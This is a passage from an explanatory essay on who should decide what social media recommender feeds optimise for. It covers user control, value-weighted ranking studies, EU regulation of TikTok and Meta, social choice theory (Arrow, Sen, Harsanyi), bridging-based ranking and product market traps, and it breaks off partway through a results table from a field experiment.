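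Gabriel also considers correctness. He thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to current morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing the same.

### The case for letting users decide

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, not merely for her own good. She usually knows her circumstances better than anyone else, and she develops her judgement by making choices, including poor ones. A company that decided horror films were bad for people's nerves would be wrong about a nurse who unwinds with one after every night shift.

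Gabriel points out that people also want things that harm them, because they lack information, have an addiction or care too little about their own future. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he adds that people who have had few opportunities may ask for little because they have learned not to expect more.

Mill's defenders can accept all this without overriding anyone's choices. A company can warn a user that she is about to start her fourth hour of videos, or let her set a rule at noon that closes the app at midnight, and the standard is still her own. Mill did not object to persuading people. He also did not extend his argument to children, which matters because many current disputes about feeds concern teenagers.

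User choice can't settle everything, because every feed needs a default for new users who haven't yet expressed any wishes. Many people also keep the setting they start with, as they did with hidden like counts on Instagram. Thaler and Sunstein would choose the default that leaves people better off by their own judgement, but somebody has to guess that judgement in advance.

A company could ask everyone to choose a standard when they sign up. Someone would still have to write the options, and people in a hurry will tap the first one. Setting a default isn't the compulsion that Mill opposed if people know what the default is and can easily change it.

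### What users can now control

In 2025 and 2026, Meta introduced tools on Instagram, Threads and Facebook that let people request topics or describe what they want in plain language. Meta's October 2026 announcement describes the Facebook version. A page called "Your algorithm" lets people add and manage topics for their feed and for Reels, Facebook's short videos. After clicking "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, they can also say in their own words what they want more or less of. A language model helps interpret the request, and the recommendations change within the same session.

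A request could be much more precise than a like. Someone can ask for hiking videos but not ones that sell equipment, which would be hard to convey through likes. But Meta says it combines these requests with everything it infers from people's behaviour, so it still decides how much a request counts. It also decides which posts are available, how the model interprets requests, and what people see if they never make one. The announcement gives no figures on how many people use the tools.

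Whether a control works can depend on how much weight the algorithm gives a user's request. Suppose pressing "not interested" takes 2 points off the score of every dieting video, while watching one to the end adds 5. A teenager who presses the button and then watches the next dieting video to the end will see more of them than before.

In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, described a similar problem on TikTok. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, the Commission believes the "not interested" button may fail because the algorithm puts watch time ahead of a user's wish to see less of something. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok rejects it. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes a spokesperson saying the company gives users "direct and intuitive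 control over their content experience."

### Ranking a feed by the user's values

People may also want to choose a feed by the values its posts express, which a list of topics doesn't capture. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a feed on X that lets users do this. They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. The language model GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it supported each value. Users could weight each value from −1 (see less) to 1 (see more). The system ranked posts by the weighted total of their scores, as an engagement formula does, and left tied posts in X's original order.

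Suppose Jo gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement −0.5, while Sam gives achievement 1 and caring 0.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Total for Jo | Total for Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An appeal to help a sick neighbour | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A manager thanks her team for winning a prize | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A joke about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jo sees the appeal first and Sam sees the prize. For each of them, the other two posts stay in the order X chose.

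The researchers first tested whether people could recognise such a feed. They gave 141 American users a questionnaire about their values and collected posts from each person's own feed, about 270 at a time. They then showed each person two lists of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value the person held strongly. People picked out the value-ranked list in 76% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. The rate was 90% for caring but only 47% for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming others.

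In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. Some could change only one value, others up to five, and others all 19. People correctly picked their own feed in 72.6% of trials if they had changed one value and 61.5% if they had changed more. If people guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell the lists apart, they recognised their feed in about 45% of trials with one value and 23% with several.

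Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people struggled to keep several values in mind, but they did not test this explanation. The feed may also have become less distinctive, since a post can reach the top by scoring well on any of the chosen values. After the initial drop, recognition did not fall significantly further as people changed more values.

The feeds people designed were very different from X's. For the 47 participants who could change every weight, the average Kendall's tau between their feed's order and X's was 0.06. Kendall's tau is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, the two feeds put any two posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if one feed had been shuffled at random.

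Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But a randomly shuffled feed would also score about zero, so the figure doesn't show that the new order was better. The posts that moved up are more informative. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, while people's own weights gave the biggest boost to posts about the welfare of others. All the posts still came from a feed X had already selected for engagement. Nobody used the new feeds for longer than one session, so the study can't show whether people would keep using them or benefit from them.

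In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered users many more values. They collected 145 from six existing lists, three from psychology and three from research on online platforms. They removed those that a model couldn't detect in a single post and merged those that tended to appear together, which left 78. In an experiment with 257 people, those given all 78 could express what they wanted more precisely than those given values from only one list. Schwartz's shorter list has the advantage of showing which values tend to conflict, such as tradition and independent thought. The drop in recognition is also a reason for caution about long lists, because people may be able to specify a feed in more detail than they can check.

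Designers still decide a lot in both systems. In the 19-value system, GPT-4o's scores were closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were, but an average can hide disagreement. One reader may see equality in a post about a street protest, while another sees a threat to public order. Kolluri and colleagues also left out diversity of content, because it is a property of a whole feed rather than a single post. Users therefore can't ask for a mixture of opinions by adjusting the scores of individual posts.

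### When one person's choice affects others

*On Liberty* gives people the final say only over what concerns themselves. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) makes a related distinction between AI that serves its operator's goals and AI that serves society's, which differ when the system affects other people. If a man asks his feed for every post that reveals where his former partner is, the company should refuse, even if he would still want this after a month's reflection.

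The line is harder to draw when many harmless choices add up. Each of ten million voters can reasonably ask for fewer posts from the other party, but if they all do, a country may end up with citizens who rarely hear their opponents' arguments. Most societies already have a rule against what the stalker does, but few have one about how much of the other side a person should read. *Aligned with Whom?* treats such gaps as a separate problem that requires new norms as well as enforcement of the old ones.

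Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could limit how far any user departs from the rest of the population, so that people can turn a value down but not mute it. This goes well beyond what Mill would allow, because the woman who mutes all political posts has not harmed anyone in particular. Defending the limit would require arguing that citizens owe each other some attention, which many people would deny.

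### Companies and experts

The best case for letting the company decide is that it already runs the system. It can respond within hours to a flood of spam, it has the data to see what a change does, and it must set the default anyway. Newspaper editors choose what to print without asking readers to vote, and most people think editors have that right.

But a company also has an interest in the result, as Facebook's reluctance to let its "meaningful social interactions" metric fall suggests. Defenders can reply that dissatisfied users are free to leave, but this argument is weaker for a social network than for a newspaper, because leaving a network can mean losing contact with friends. A company can answer part of the objection by publishing its standard and letting outsiders check whether it complies. People would then know what to object to, though they still wouldn't have a say in the standard.

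Experts have less to gain from keeping people on an app, and they may know things that users can't learn from their own experience. A psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of patients with eating disorders can recognise a dangerous pattern of videos before a fifteen-year-old can. Gabriel also notes that people disagree less about the core elements of wellbeing, such as health, safety and relationships, than about most moral questions.

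But knowing what causes harm is different from knowing how much of it to accept. Suppose a study found that removing all dieting videos would prevent 50 cases of illness a year and deprive two million people of advice they found useful. The psychiatrist is well placed to judge whether the estimate of 50 cases is right. She has no special authority over whether preventing them justifies the loss, because Gabriel argues that we can't work out what we ought to do from facts alone. This is a good reason to have experts estimate the effects of a feed and leave the decision to somebody else.

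### Standards negotiated for a role

Different standards can govern different recommenders. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them. Their main example is a general-purpose assistant. A good one respects its users' values, doesn't manipulate them, leaves hard choices to them and may refuse to help them hurt other people.

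On this view, preferences are evidence about the standard but not the standard itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that companies already train chatbots roughly this way, by asking people whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it. A video company could ask parents and teenagers whether a video is a good recommendation for a thirteen-year-old, as well as counting how many thirteen-year-olds finish it.

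The idea suits recommenders because they do different jobs. A music app does well if it plays songs the listener enjoys and sometimes surprises her. People expect a news app to be accurate and to include important stories that few would click on. The user's wishes matter in both cases, but they should count for more in the music app.

Negotiation can also protect people whom a majority would ignore. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a system that produces copyrighted stories, and suggest giving the copyright holders a veto. Most viewers might enjoy clips of strangers embarrassing themselves in public, but the strangers could also have a veto.

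They also think it is easier to agree on a few rules than on how to compare every possible outcome. People can accept the same rule for different reasons, and no company has to be unusually generous. But the negotiations might still fail, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have several replies:

- A system could follow the rules that people *would* agree to, without waiting for an actual agreement.
- If a system has little effect on outsiders, people who disagree can each use their own version.
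- If it seriously harms outsiders, the parties have a strong reason to settle at least on minimum safety rules.

The second reply works well for music but much less well for political news, where what one person reads affects how other people are governed. The first reply still requires somebody to say what people would have agreed to, and a company could easily imagine an agreement that suits it. People can also disagree about the role itself. Facebook's feed is a noticeboard for friends, a source of news and a place to advertise, and these roles call for different standards.

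### Asking the public

A standard that the public has debated and endorsed has an authority that a company's or an expert's judgement lacks. Gabriel argues that democratic processes can do more than show that a principle is justified, because people have actually accepted it. Ireland used such a process for its abortion law. In 2017 an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence over several weekends, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, about two-thirds of referendum voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Politicians had avoided acting on this hard moral question for decades, and the wider public reached much the same conclusion as the assembly.

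A feed is harder to govern in this way, because its engineers make many changes and its users live all over the world. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies. In December 2012, about 88% of voters rejected a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. But the result was binding only if 30% of users voted, and fewer than 1% did, so Facebook went ahead. The vote involved little deliberation, and the low turnout may reflect how Facebook ran it more than how much users cared.

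Gabriel describes a proposal to divide decisions into tiers, in which the public chooses an AI system's fundamental goals and delegates the detailed rules. An assembly then doesn't have to vote on every weight in the formula. Its members could decide, for instance, that a feed for children must not use watch time, and leave engineers to work out what to use instead.

Their principles would have to be that specific to be of much use. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that they converged on principles like fairness, privacy and avoiding harm but differed substantially on what these meant. Private industry wrote the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa or South America.

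Members of an assembly also know who they are, and may choose whatever suits people like them. Rawls proposed correcting for this by imagining that you choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing your own beliefs or position in society. Someone choosing rules for a feed would then not know whether she was a comedian with a million followers, a busy parent or a boy whose classmates mocked him online.

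Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and to leave them some control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. That gives the boy's interests more weight than one vote in a million would. But reasonable people could still disagree about how much of the comedian's freedom to give up for his sake.

### What the law requires

Law can bind companies that would rather not comply. In a democracy, elected representatives write the law and courts hear appeals. But a government with power over feeds can use it to hide its critics. Legislators can reduce this danger by limiting the law to addressing serious risks and giving people options, while leaving most ranking decisions alone.

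The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes roughly this approach, and requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. Each company has to examine how its own design affects people, and the European Commission then judges whether it has done enough, but the DSA doesn't define a good feed.

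In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached EU law (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It also said that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users can easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

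In July the Commission objected to similar features on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). The November finding about TikTok concerned the recommendation algorithm itself. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos.

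TikTok can still contest both findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker notes that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. A legal dispute can also end without a ruling on what a feed should be like. Khaleej Times reports that TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama in September 2026 by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenage users.

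The Commission's proposals combine two standards. Relying on explicit preferences gives more authority to what users say they want, while imposing breaks at night protects their wellbeing whether they want the breaks or not. Under either standard, a girl who presses "not interested" on dieting videos should stop getting them, but the standards conflict if a girl with an eating disorder types that she wants more of them.

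Mill's argument gives little support to granting her request, because she is a child and the videos may be making her ill. It gives much more support to granting the same request from a healthy woman of forty. The EU plans to ban children under 13 from social media and allow only limited, supervised access until 15. But a recommender usually has to estimate a user's age, and it has even less evidence of whether she is well.

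## Combining people who disagree into one target

The right to set the standard for a feed will probably belong to a group whose members disagree, whether that is a parliament, a citizens' assembly or the users themselves. Somebody has to combine their opinions into one target, and the method can affect the outcome as much as the opinions do.

### What people disagree about

Suppose two members of an assembly, Nora and Leo, are arguing about a filter that hides angry posts about politics. They may disagree about a fact. Nora thinks angry posts put people off voting, while Leo thinks they bring people out, and an experiment could show who is right. They may also disagree about values. Leo thinks people ought to be angry about an unjust law, while Nora thinks public debate should be calm. Knowing exactly how the filter affected turnout might not settle that disagreement.

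Nora and Leo may instead hold the same values but weigh them differently. Suppose both accept that the filter blocks 100 insults a day and hides 20 legitimate complaints by mistake. Nora thinks hiding one complaint is as bad as letting two insults through, so for her the mistakes are as bad as 40 insults, and she supports the filter. Leo thinks hiding one complaint is as bad as letting ten insults through, which makes the mistakes as bad as 200 insults, so he opposes it. Counting the insults again would not show whose weighting is right.

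Many arguments about recommenders are about how much weight to give each value. Stray and colleagues point out that free expression conflicts with safety, and that privacy can conflict with usefulness. For example, a platform might be able to infer that a user has a particular disease. An early warning could help her, but respect for her privacy is a reason not to try. Few people think either privacy or health is worthless, but they can disagree about which matters more in this case.

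More data settles only disagreements about facts, though it can make other disagreements matter less. If engineers improved the filter so that it hid 5 legitimate complaints instead of 20, Leo would consider that as bad as 50 insults and would support the filter too. He and Nora would still weigh complaints differently, but they would no longer need to resolve that difference.

### A vote with no clear winner

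Suppose the assembly agrees on the facts and has to choose a feed's main target, which could be to make users calm, informed or connected to each other.

| Share of members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Calm | Informed | Connected |
| 35% | Informed | Connected | Calm |
| 25% | Connected | Calm | Informed |

If the members vote on two targets at a time, 65% prefer calm to informed, 75% prefer informed to connected, and 60% prefer connected to calm. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though every member has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785.

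Other methods do produce a winner, but not the same one. Calm wins if only first choices are counted. Informed wins under the Borda count, which gives each target two points for a first place and one for a second. For every 100 members, informed gets 110 points, calm 105 and connected 85.

The chair could also hold a vote between two targets and then put the winner up against the third. If the first vote is between informed and connected, calm wins in the end. If it is between calm and informed, connected wins, and if it is between connected and calm, informed wins. A chair who knows the members' rankings can therefore get any result she likes by choosing the order of the votes.

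Whoever draws up the list of options can also change which one wins. Suppose the company removes "connected", which came last in the Borda count. "Calm" then beats "informed" by 65 points to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings could avoid such problems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out, he required a method to meet these conditions:

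- **Unrestricted domain:** it works whatever rankings people have.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preferences the group's ranking must always follow.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

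Arrow proved that with at least three options and two people, no method meets all five conditions. Voting on pairs fails to produce an ordering, as the assembly found. The Borda count breaks independence, because withdrawing "connected" reversed the order of "calm" and "informed". A company that always put "calm" first would break the Pareto condition whenever everybody preferred something else.

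Arrow's theorem rules out any method that meets all his conditions, uses only people's rankings, and gives a complete ranking for every possible set of opinions. It doesn't imply that every vote ends in a cycle, or that all methods are equally bad. If there are only two options, a majority vote meets the conditions. The political scientist William Riker and his followers concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Others reply that some of Arrow's conditions are too strict. Even if they are right, a company that claims to follow "what our users want" should say how it combined their answers, because another method could have given a different result.

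Suppose the options are 10, 30 or 60 minutes of news a day, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority votes on pairs don't produce a cycle when opinions follow this pattern. The middle option is then never anybody's last choice. But calm, informed and connected are each somebody's last choice, so no ordering of them fits the pattern. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, makes the same point about Condorcet's original example, which has the same three rankings.

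### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Amartya Sen found a related conflict between giving people what they all prefer and letting each person decide private matters. He imagined one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel, which a prudish man, a lewd man or nobody will read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

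Suppose a prude and a lewd man share one copy of a book, and each decides whether he reads it. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so it is better for nobody to read it than for him to. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so it is better for him to read it than for nobody to. But both men would prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd man, so the three judgements form a cycle. Sen proved that no method can always avoid such cycles if it must accept any preferences, respect unanimous ones, and let at least two people each decide one private matter.

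A recommender could avoid the paradox by counting only what users want for their own feeds. This would exclude the prude's objection to somebody else's pleasure. But it would also exclude a girl's wish that her classmates not see a video mocking her, and she has a much better claim. A company that ignores preferences about other people's feeds therefore has to decide which of them concern real harm to the person who holds them.

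### Counting how much people care

Arrow's conditions apply to methods that use only the order of people's preferences. The 40% may care a lot about calm and hardly mind which of the other targets comes second. A method that also uses the strength of people's preferences can avoid the cycle.

Economists often measure strength of preference with gambles. Suppose a member of the 40% group can choose between an informed feed for certain and a gamble that gives her either a calm feed or a connected one. If she is indifferent when the chance of the calm feed is 70%, then the informed feed is worth 0.7 to her on a scale where calm is 1 and connected is 0.

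John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under three assumptions, the value of an option to a group must be a weighted sum of its value to each person. The first assumption is that each person's choices between gambles follow the standard consistency rules of expected-utility theory. The second is that the group's choices follow the same rules. The third is that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group is too.

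For the assembly, this means multiplying each target's value to a group of members by that group's share of the vote. The table shows how much the result depends on those values.

| Assumption | Calm | Informed | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives their second choice 0.5 | 0.525 | **0.550** | 0.425 |
| The 40% group gives its second choice only 0.1 | **0.525** | 0.390 | 0.425 |
| The 35% group gives its second choice 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.550 | **0.565** |
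| Everyone gives their second choice 0.5, but the 25% group counts double | 0.650 | 0.550 | **0.675** |

Second choices are worth 0.5, apart from the change named in each row. The first row has the same order as the Borda count, which in effect assumes that everyone's second choice is halfway in value between their first and last. Each target wins in at least one row, though nobody's ranking has changed.

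The main difficulty, in the last row, is comparing how strongly different people care. Someone's choices between gambles show how strongly she prefers one target to another compared with her other preferences. They can't show whether she cares twice as much as her neighbour, because doubling all her utilities would leave her choices the same. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

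Recommender companies already weigh users' interests against each other, whether or not such comparisons make sense. If a company maximises total watch time, someone who watches for five hours a day counts ten times as much as someone who watches for half an hour. Measuring preferences by what people would pay gives the rich more influence. Rescaling everyone's preferences to run from 0 to 1 gives a person who barely cares about the outcome the same weight as someone whose safety depends on it.

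Sen answered that rough comparisons are often enough. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he used the example of Nero fiddling while Rome burned. We can be confident that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained, even if we can't say exactly how much one person's suffering weighs against another's. He also doubted that numbers derived from gambles measure wellbeing at all, since they may reflect people's attitudes to risk.

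### Ranking what both sides approve of

A sum can also favour a post that delights one group and annoys another. If post P has an approval score of 0.9 in one group and 0.3 in the other, while post Q has 0.55 in both, P ranks higher, with a total of 1.2 against 1.1. Bridging-based ranking tries to correct this by favouring items that people on both sides of a divide value.

| Way of combining the scores, for equal groups | Post P | Post Q |
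|---|---|---|
| Average | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Lower score | 0.30 | **0.55** |
| One score multiplied by the other | 0.27 | **0.30** |

P has the higher average if the group that loves it makes up more than about 42% of users. With the minimum, group size makes no difference, so a group with 5% of users can lower a post's score as much as one with 95%. A company can also mix the two formulas, and Q ranks first if the minimum gets more than a sixth of the weight.

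*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes how such systems work in practice. Polis, a tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. It sorts people into two to five groups by how they voted, then gives the most prominence to statements supported across the groups. Twitter's Community Notes, which adds user-written corrections to misleading posts, displays a note only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful.

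Ovadya and Thorburn's case for bridging starts from the fact that people's attention is limited and brings money and power to those who get it. A system that allocates attention therefore also rewards some kinds of behaviour. Many feeds reward inflammatory posts, as several political parties complained to Facebook. If posts that opponents respect did better instead, people would have a reason to write them. They don't want to end conflict or move everyone to the political centre. A reader can approve of a post because it is fair to her side while still disagreeing with it.

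They also don't suggest simply showing people more from the other side, which can make relations worse. They want to increase understanding and trust across divides, and they treat approval from both sides as a promising but imperfect sign of this. Puppy videos, for example, would score very well without increasing either. An algorithm might also find divisions that don't matter, such as one between librarians and people who like fishing.

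The more serious objection is that ranking by common ground can push down a minority's justified complaint. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of both the left and the right. A post about how the police treat its members scores 0.9 among them and 0.2 among everybody else. A joke mocking them scores 0 among them and 0.6 among everybody else. If the algorithm groups users only as left or right, the complaint scores about 0.24 on each side and the joke 0.57, so the joke ranks much higher.

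If the minority is treated as a third group, the joke's lowest score becomes 0 and it drops to the bottom, but the complaint's lowest score is still 0.2. This lets the minority block an insult without helping its complaint reach other people. Many justified protests have been unpopular outside the group that made them. In 1961, for instance, a Gallup poll found that far more Americans disapproved than approved of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses.

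Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the left and right can share a prejudice, and that destructive conflict may sometimes drive social change. They suggest limiting which kinds of bridging to encourage, and comparing the risks with those of current feeds, which nobody examined as carefully before launch. That comparison is fair, but engagement ranking can at least spread a minority's complaint quickly when many people find it shocking. A company that adopts bridging would need another way for such complaints to reach people.

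Bridging also needs its own definition. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between partisans but increased their support for political violence. Someone has to judge whether such a change is an improvement.

### Why personal feeds don't remove the problem

Giving each person a different feed may be enough for music, but on a social platform, what other people use can change what is good for you.

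Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. On average, users would *pay* $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 for Instagram. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for this.

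Both answers make sense if staying off a platform is much worse when everybody else is on it. If a world without the platform counts as zero, the averages imply these values:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| You use it and so does everyone else | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone else uses it and you don't | −$79 | −$53 |

Students value using TikTok $55 more than being the only person without it, so each of them stays. Yet the average student would be better off if they all left together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It doesn't depend on weak self-control or ignorance, so helping each student reflect on her own choices wouldn't free her from it. When the researchers asked users who wished the platform didn't exist why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

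When Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, users wanted the apps to exist. This suggests that users didn't say they would pay just because they dislike technology companies or hate seeing people on their phones. Some students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at their university. Those doubts probably don't explain the result, because students who thought the deactivation more likely were willing to pay more.

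The participants were students, and only about half of those who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the exact figures may not apply to users in general. The experiment was also about whole platforms, not ways of ranking posts. But a personal feed can create a similar trap. If everybody at school is discussing last night's videos, a girl may ask her feed for them so that she isn't left out, even though she wishes nobody had seen them. An algorithm that grants each request separately can't act on that wish.

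The trap does not mean that a university should simply ban TikTok, because a ban would override the four in ten TikTok users who would not pay to have everyone leave. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) discuss milder options, including voluntary ways for people to leave together. They think the strongest case is for regulating features that make life worse for people who stay away, because such features let a company attract users without improving its product.

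### One post, different values

People can also agree on a target but disagree about which posts serve it. Even if the assembly votes unanimously for more humility, someone still has to decide which posts express it.

In *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. The 5,211 posts came from real users' feeds. One was about how not every disability is visible. Everyone agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition. But some saw it as a strong reminder to be humble about what we assume of other people, while others saw little humility in it.

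Such disagreements were common. Epstein and colleagues compared how pairs of people had ordered the 19 values for the same post and found an average correlation of 0.2, closer to unrelated orders than to identical ones. The raters had all completed a training exercise and passed a test on what the values meant.

The figure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Most posts express few values. If two people each see a single value in a post and choose different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both see none, they agree completely, but the method excludes such cases. Epstein and colleagues therefore call the measure extremely conservative. On the 0-to-6 scale, a typical rating differed from the average of the other raters by about 1.1 points, and by about 1.6 points for humility and caring.

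Part of the difference comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A company that hires people to label posts is therefore also choosing whose values influence the labels.

Epstein and colleagues then used each person's answers to 25 questions to adjust a language model's ratings to that person. The adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with the person's own, compared with 0.26 for the average of other people's ratings. This could help a user who wants more posts that she would call humble, but not a platform that needs one definition for everyone, such as one that has promised to promote humble posts to the whole country.

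### Doing without a single target

A company can improve its feed without ranking every possible feed. Suppose it tests four alternatives to its current feed and scores each out of 10 for how calm, informed and connected users are.

| Ranking | Calm | Informed | Connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good by every target and better by at least one. Both A and C dominate the current ranking, which dominates D. All three groups in the assembly can therefore agree to drop the current ranking and D, as long as each group values all three targets at least a little. But a proposal that slightly harms one target fails, however much it improves the others, just as in the test that gave every version of a person a veto.

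Minimum scores settle some of the remaining cases. If the assembly decides that no score may fall below 4, B is out, and nobody has to say how many points of calm are worth one point of knowledge. The assembly can also restrict how the system works, for example by banning it from inferring users' illnesses. Such rules are easy to check, but they treat cases on either side of the line very differently. A fall from 4.1 to 3.9 breaks the rule, while a fall from 9 to 4 doesn't. The assembly also has to choose the minimums, and if it sets several high ones, there may be no feed that meets them all.

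That leaves A, which is better for knowledge, and C, which is better for contact with others. A partial ranking puts both above the current feed and leaves the choice between them open. *Social choice* (Sen, 2008) discusses not requiring a complete ranking as one response to Arrow. For example, a group could rank one option above another only if every member prefers it. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions and never produces a cycle, but it often gives no answer, because one person can block any comparison.

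Rough comparisons of how much people care can fill some of the gaps. The assembly's members can't agree exactly how strongly the 25% group feels, but they agree that its preferences are between 0.7 and 1.4 times as strong as everyone else's. If everybody's second choice is worth 0.5, calm and informed both have higher totals than connected anywhere in that range. Calm beats informed only if the group's preferences are more than 1.2 times as strong. The assembly can therefore reject connected as the main target without agreeing on an exact strength, but it can't yet rank calm against informed.

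The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some options would remain unranked even if we knew everything about them. Suppose Nora compares A with C and thinks neither is better. If they were exactly equal, raising A's score for calm from 6 to 6.1 would make A better. But Nora may reasonably think A still isn't better after such a small improvement, in which case A and C weren't equal to begin with. Chang says such options are "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think the word "better" is too vague for there to be an answer in such cases.

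On either view, a company that chooses A shouldn't claim that its data proved A is the better feed. It could let each user choose between A and C, though users' choices may affect each other, as they did on TikTok. It could also hold a vote, since a majority can decide between two options without a cycle. Or it could use A one month and C the next, so people who care more about the news and people who care more about their friends each get their preferred feed half the time.

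## Testing a target on real users

The assembly could compare feeds A and C because it already had scores for how calm, informed and connected each one left people. A real company has to measure these effects, and the most reliable way is a field experiment. The company gives a new ranking to a random group of users, keeps the old one for the others, and later compares the two groups.

Suppose supporters of both American parties rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and rate their own party 40 points higher on average. During an election campaign, the gap grows to 42.5 points among people with the usual ranking and to 41 among people with the new one. People became more hostile under both rankings, but the new ranking made the gap 1.5 points smaller than it would otherwise have been. Because the rankings were assigned at random, differences in age or temperament are unlikely to explain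 the result if the groups are large.

An experiment on real users can show that a ranking changed a measure, but not that the change was an improvement, however many people take part. Someone could accept that a new feed had made people less angry about politics and still think they ought to be angry.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election, without needing the platforms' help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the top posts in a feed, usually up to 50, and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned a new selection or order. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so that slower loading couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

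Three of the rankers came from a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two. The table shows each ranker's effect in standard deviations. Results in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
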